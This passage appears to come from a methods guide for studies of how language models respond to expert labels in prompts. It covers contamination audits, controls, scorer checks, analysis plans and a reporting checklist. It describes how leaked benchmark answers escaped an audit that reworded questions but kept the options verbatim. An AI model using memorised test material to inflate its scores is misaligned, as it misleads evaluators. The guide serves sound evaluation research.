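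In the first attempt, which failed, the training text ended with the letter of the correct option, as in "Answer: A." But the scoring software never showed the model any letters. It checked which option's text the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions and rose by 4 on the others. The model had learned to favour whichever option came first, which it chose for 68% of the leaked questions and 19% of unseen ones.

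The usual measure of training progress had looked fine. Opoku and Banahene caught the problem because they had decided beforehand that the leak must raise accuracy on the leaked questions by at least 5 points relative to the others. Without that rule, they might have concluded that leaked answers do no harm.

Opoku and Banahene then repeated the experiment with the text of the correct option in place of its letter. Accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 49 points relative to the others, but the audit still detected nothing. Its reworded versions changed the question but kept the options word for word, so the memorised text was just as useful, and accuracy on them rose by 51 points. When they reworded the options as well, the gain fell to 24 points, or about 20 on average over four training runs, so a comparison with those versions would have exposed the leak.

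The negative control used the same training without the leaked questions. No measure moved by more than 2 points, so the training procedure itself did not cause the large gains.

Both failures could easily occur in a study of expert labels. If the record contains the diagnosis as a code, such as "1", and the prompt doesn't explain the code, the model may be unable to use it, so a low score would not show that the model resists labels. A label hidden in the case text would go unnoticed, like the memorised answers that appeared in both versions of a question.

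As a positive control, the researcher can tell the model that the physician's label is correct and ask it to repeat the label. Accuracy with correct labels should be close to 100%. If it isn't, the software is probably parsing the answers incorrectly or the model can't interpret the label. As a negative control that tests only the scoring, the researcher can score the no-hint answers against reference labels shuffled among the cases, which should give a *J* near zero.

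Researchers should also check scoring software against human judgement when answers are more complicated than "yes" or "no". Yang and colleagues did this for a second task, in which models tried to reproduce a known code change. Both matches the software reported for one model were false, so they drew no conclusions from that task. Arawjo similarly warns that even when a language model used as a scorer agrees closely with people, it is not safe to run significance tests on its raw scores. The analysis should use a sample of human labels to correct for the scorer's bias.

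### Prompts, examples and the analysis plan

Prompts in different conditions should differ only in the feature under test. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also advises using the same model settings when comparing prompts, and the same scoring in every kind of comparison. Each prompt should contain only one case.

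Studies should choose and test worked examples more carefully than they usually do. Ahmad and colleagues found that adding one example to the prompt raised a video model's measured accuracy by 16 points. Across five different examples, the average gain was only 6 points, which could have been chance. They recommend at least four sets of examples, equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels within each set, and a baseline with no examples. If the examples include a physician who is sometimes wrong, studies should also vary the order of the right and wrong answers, because Meditron's results depended heavily on that order.

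The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row for each case, condition and run, containing the reference label, the hint, the model's full reply and the answer that the software extracted. Readers could use it to calculate every measure in this section and to resolve questions that published totals leave open, such as which of Meditron's four inconsistent accuracies was wrong. Replies that the software can't read should stay in the file, and the plan should state how to count them. *A, B, C, or Stable?* counts them as incorrect when it tallies fixed and broken answers.

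Researchers should fix the analysis plan in advance because hint studies allow many comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, about one will look significant by chance even if no hint has any effect. A correction such as Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons, reduces this risk. The plan should state the main comparison, the smallest difference of interest, the number of cases and the rule for excluding cases.

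Researchers can correct a bad plan if they do so openly. Opoku and Banahene had set a length limit for the models' answers on a set of maths problems, and one model reached it before finishing its answer on 41% of them. They announced a rerun with a higher limit and reported both sets of results. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 71% to 93%, though the audit's conclusion did not change. They also admitted that running a second ARC experiment broke their rule against doing so, and told sceptical readers to rely on the first.

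### A reporting checklist

- The claim, and how the people who use the model would obtain any label in its prompt.
- The source of the reference labels, the base rate, and whether the hint came from the same expert.
- The complete prompt for every condition, with the model version, settings and date.
- The number of cases, how the researcher chose that number, and how many cases share a source.
- Accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate in each condition.
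- Answers fixed and broken relative to the no-hint baseline, separately for yes-cases and no-cases.
- Intervals for the main differences, and how many answers change when the same prompt runs twice.
- Results for each set of examples as well as their average.
- The positive and negative controls, including any that failed.
- The case-level file, the original plan and every departure from it.
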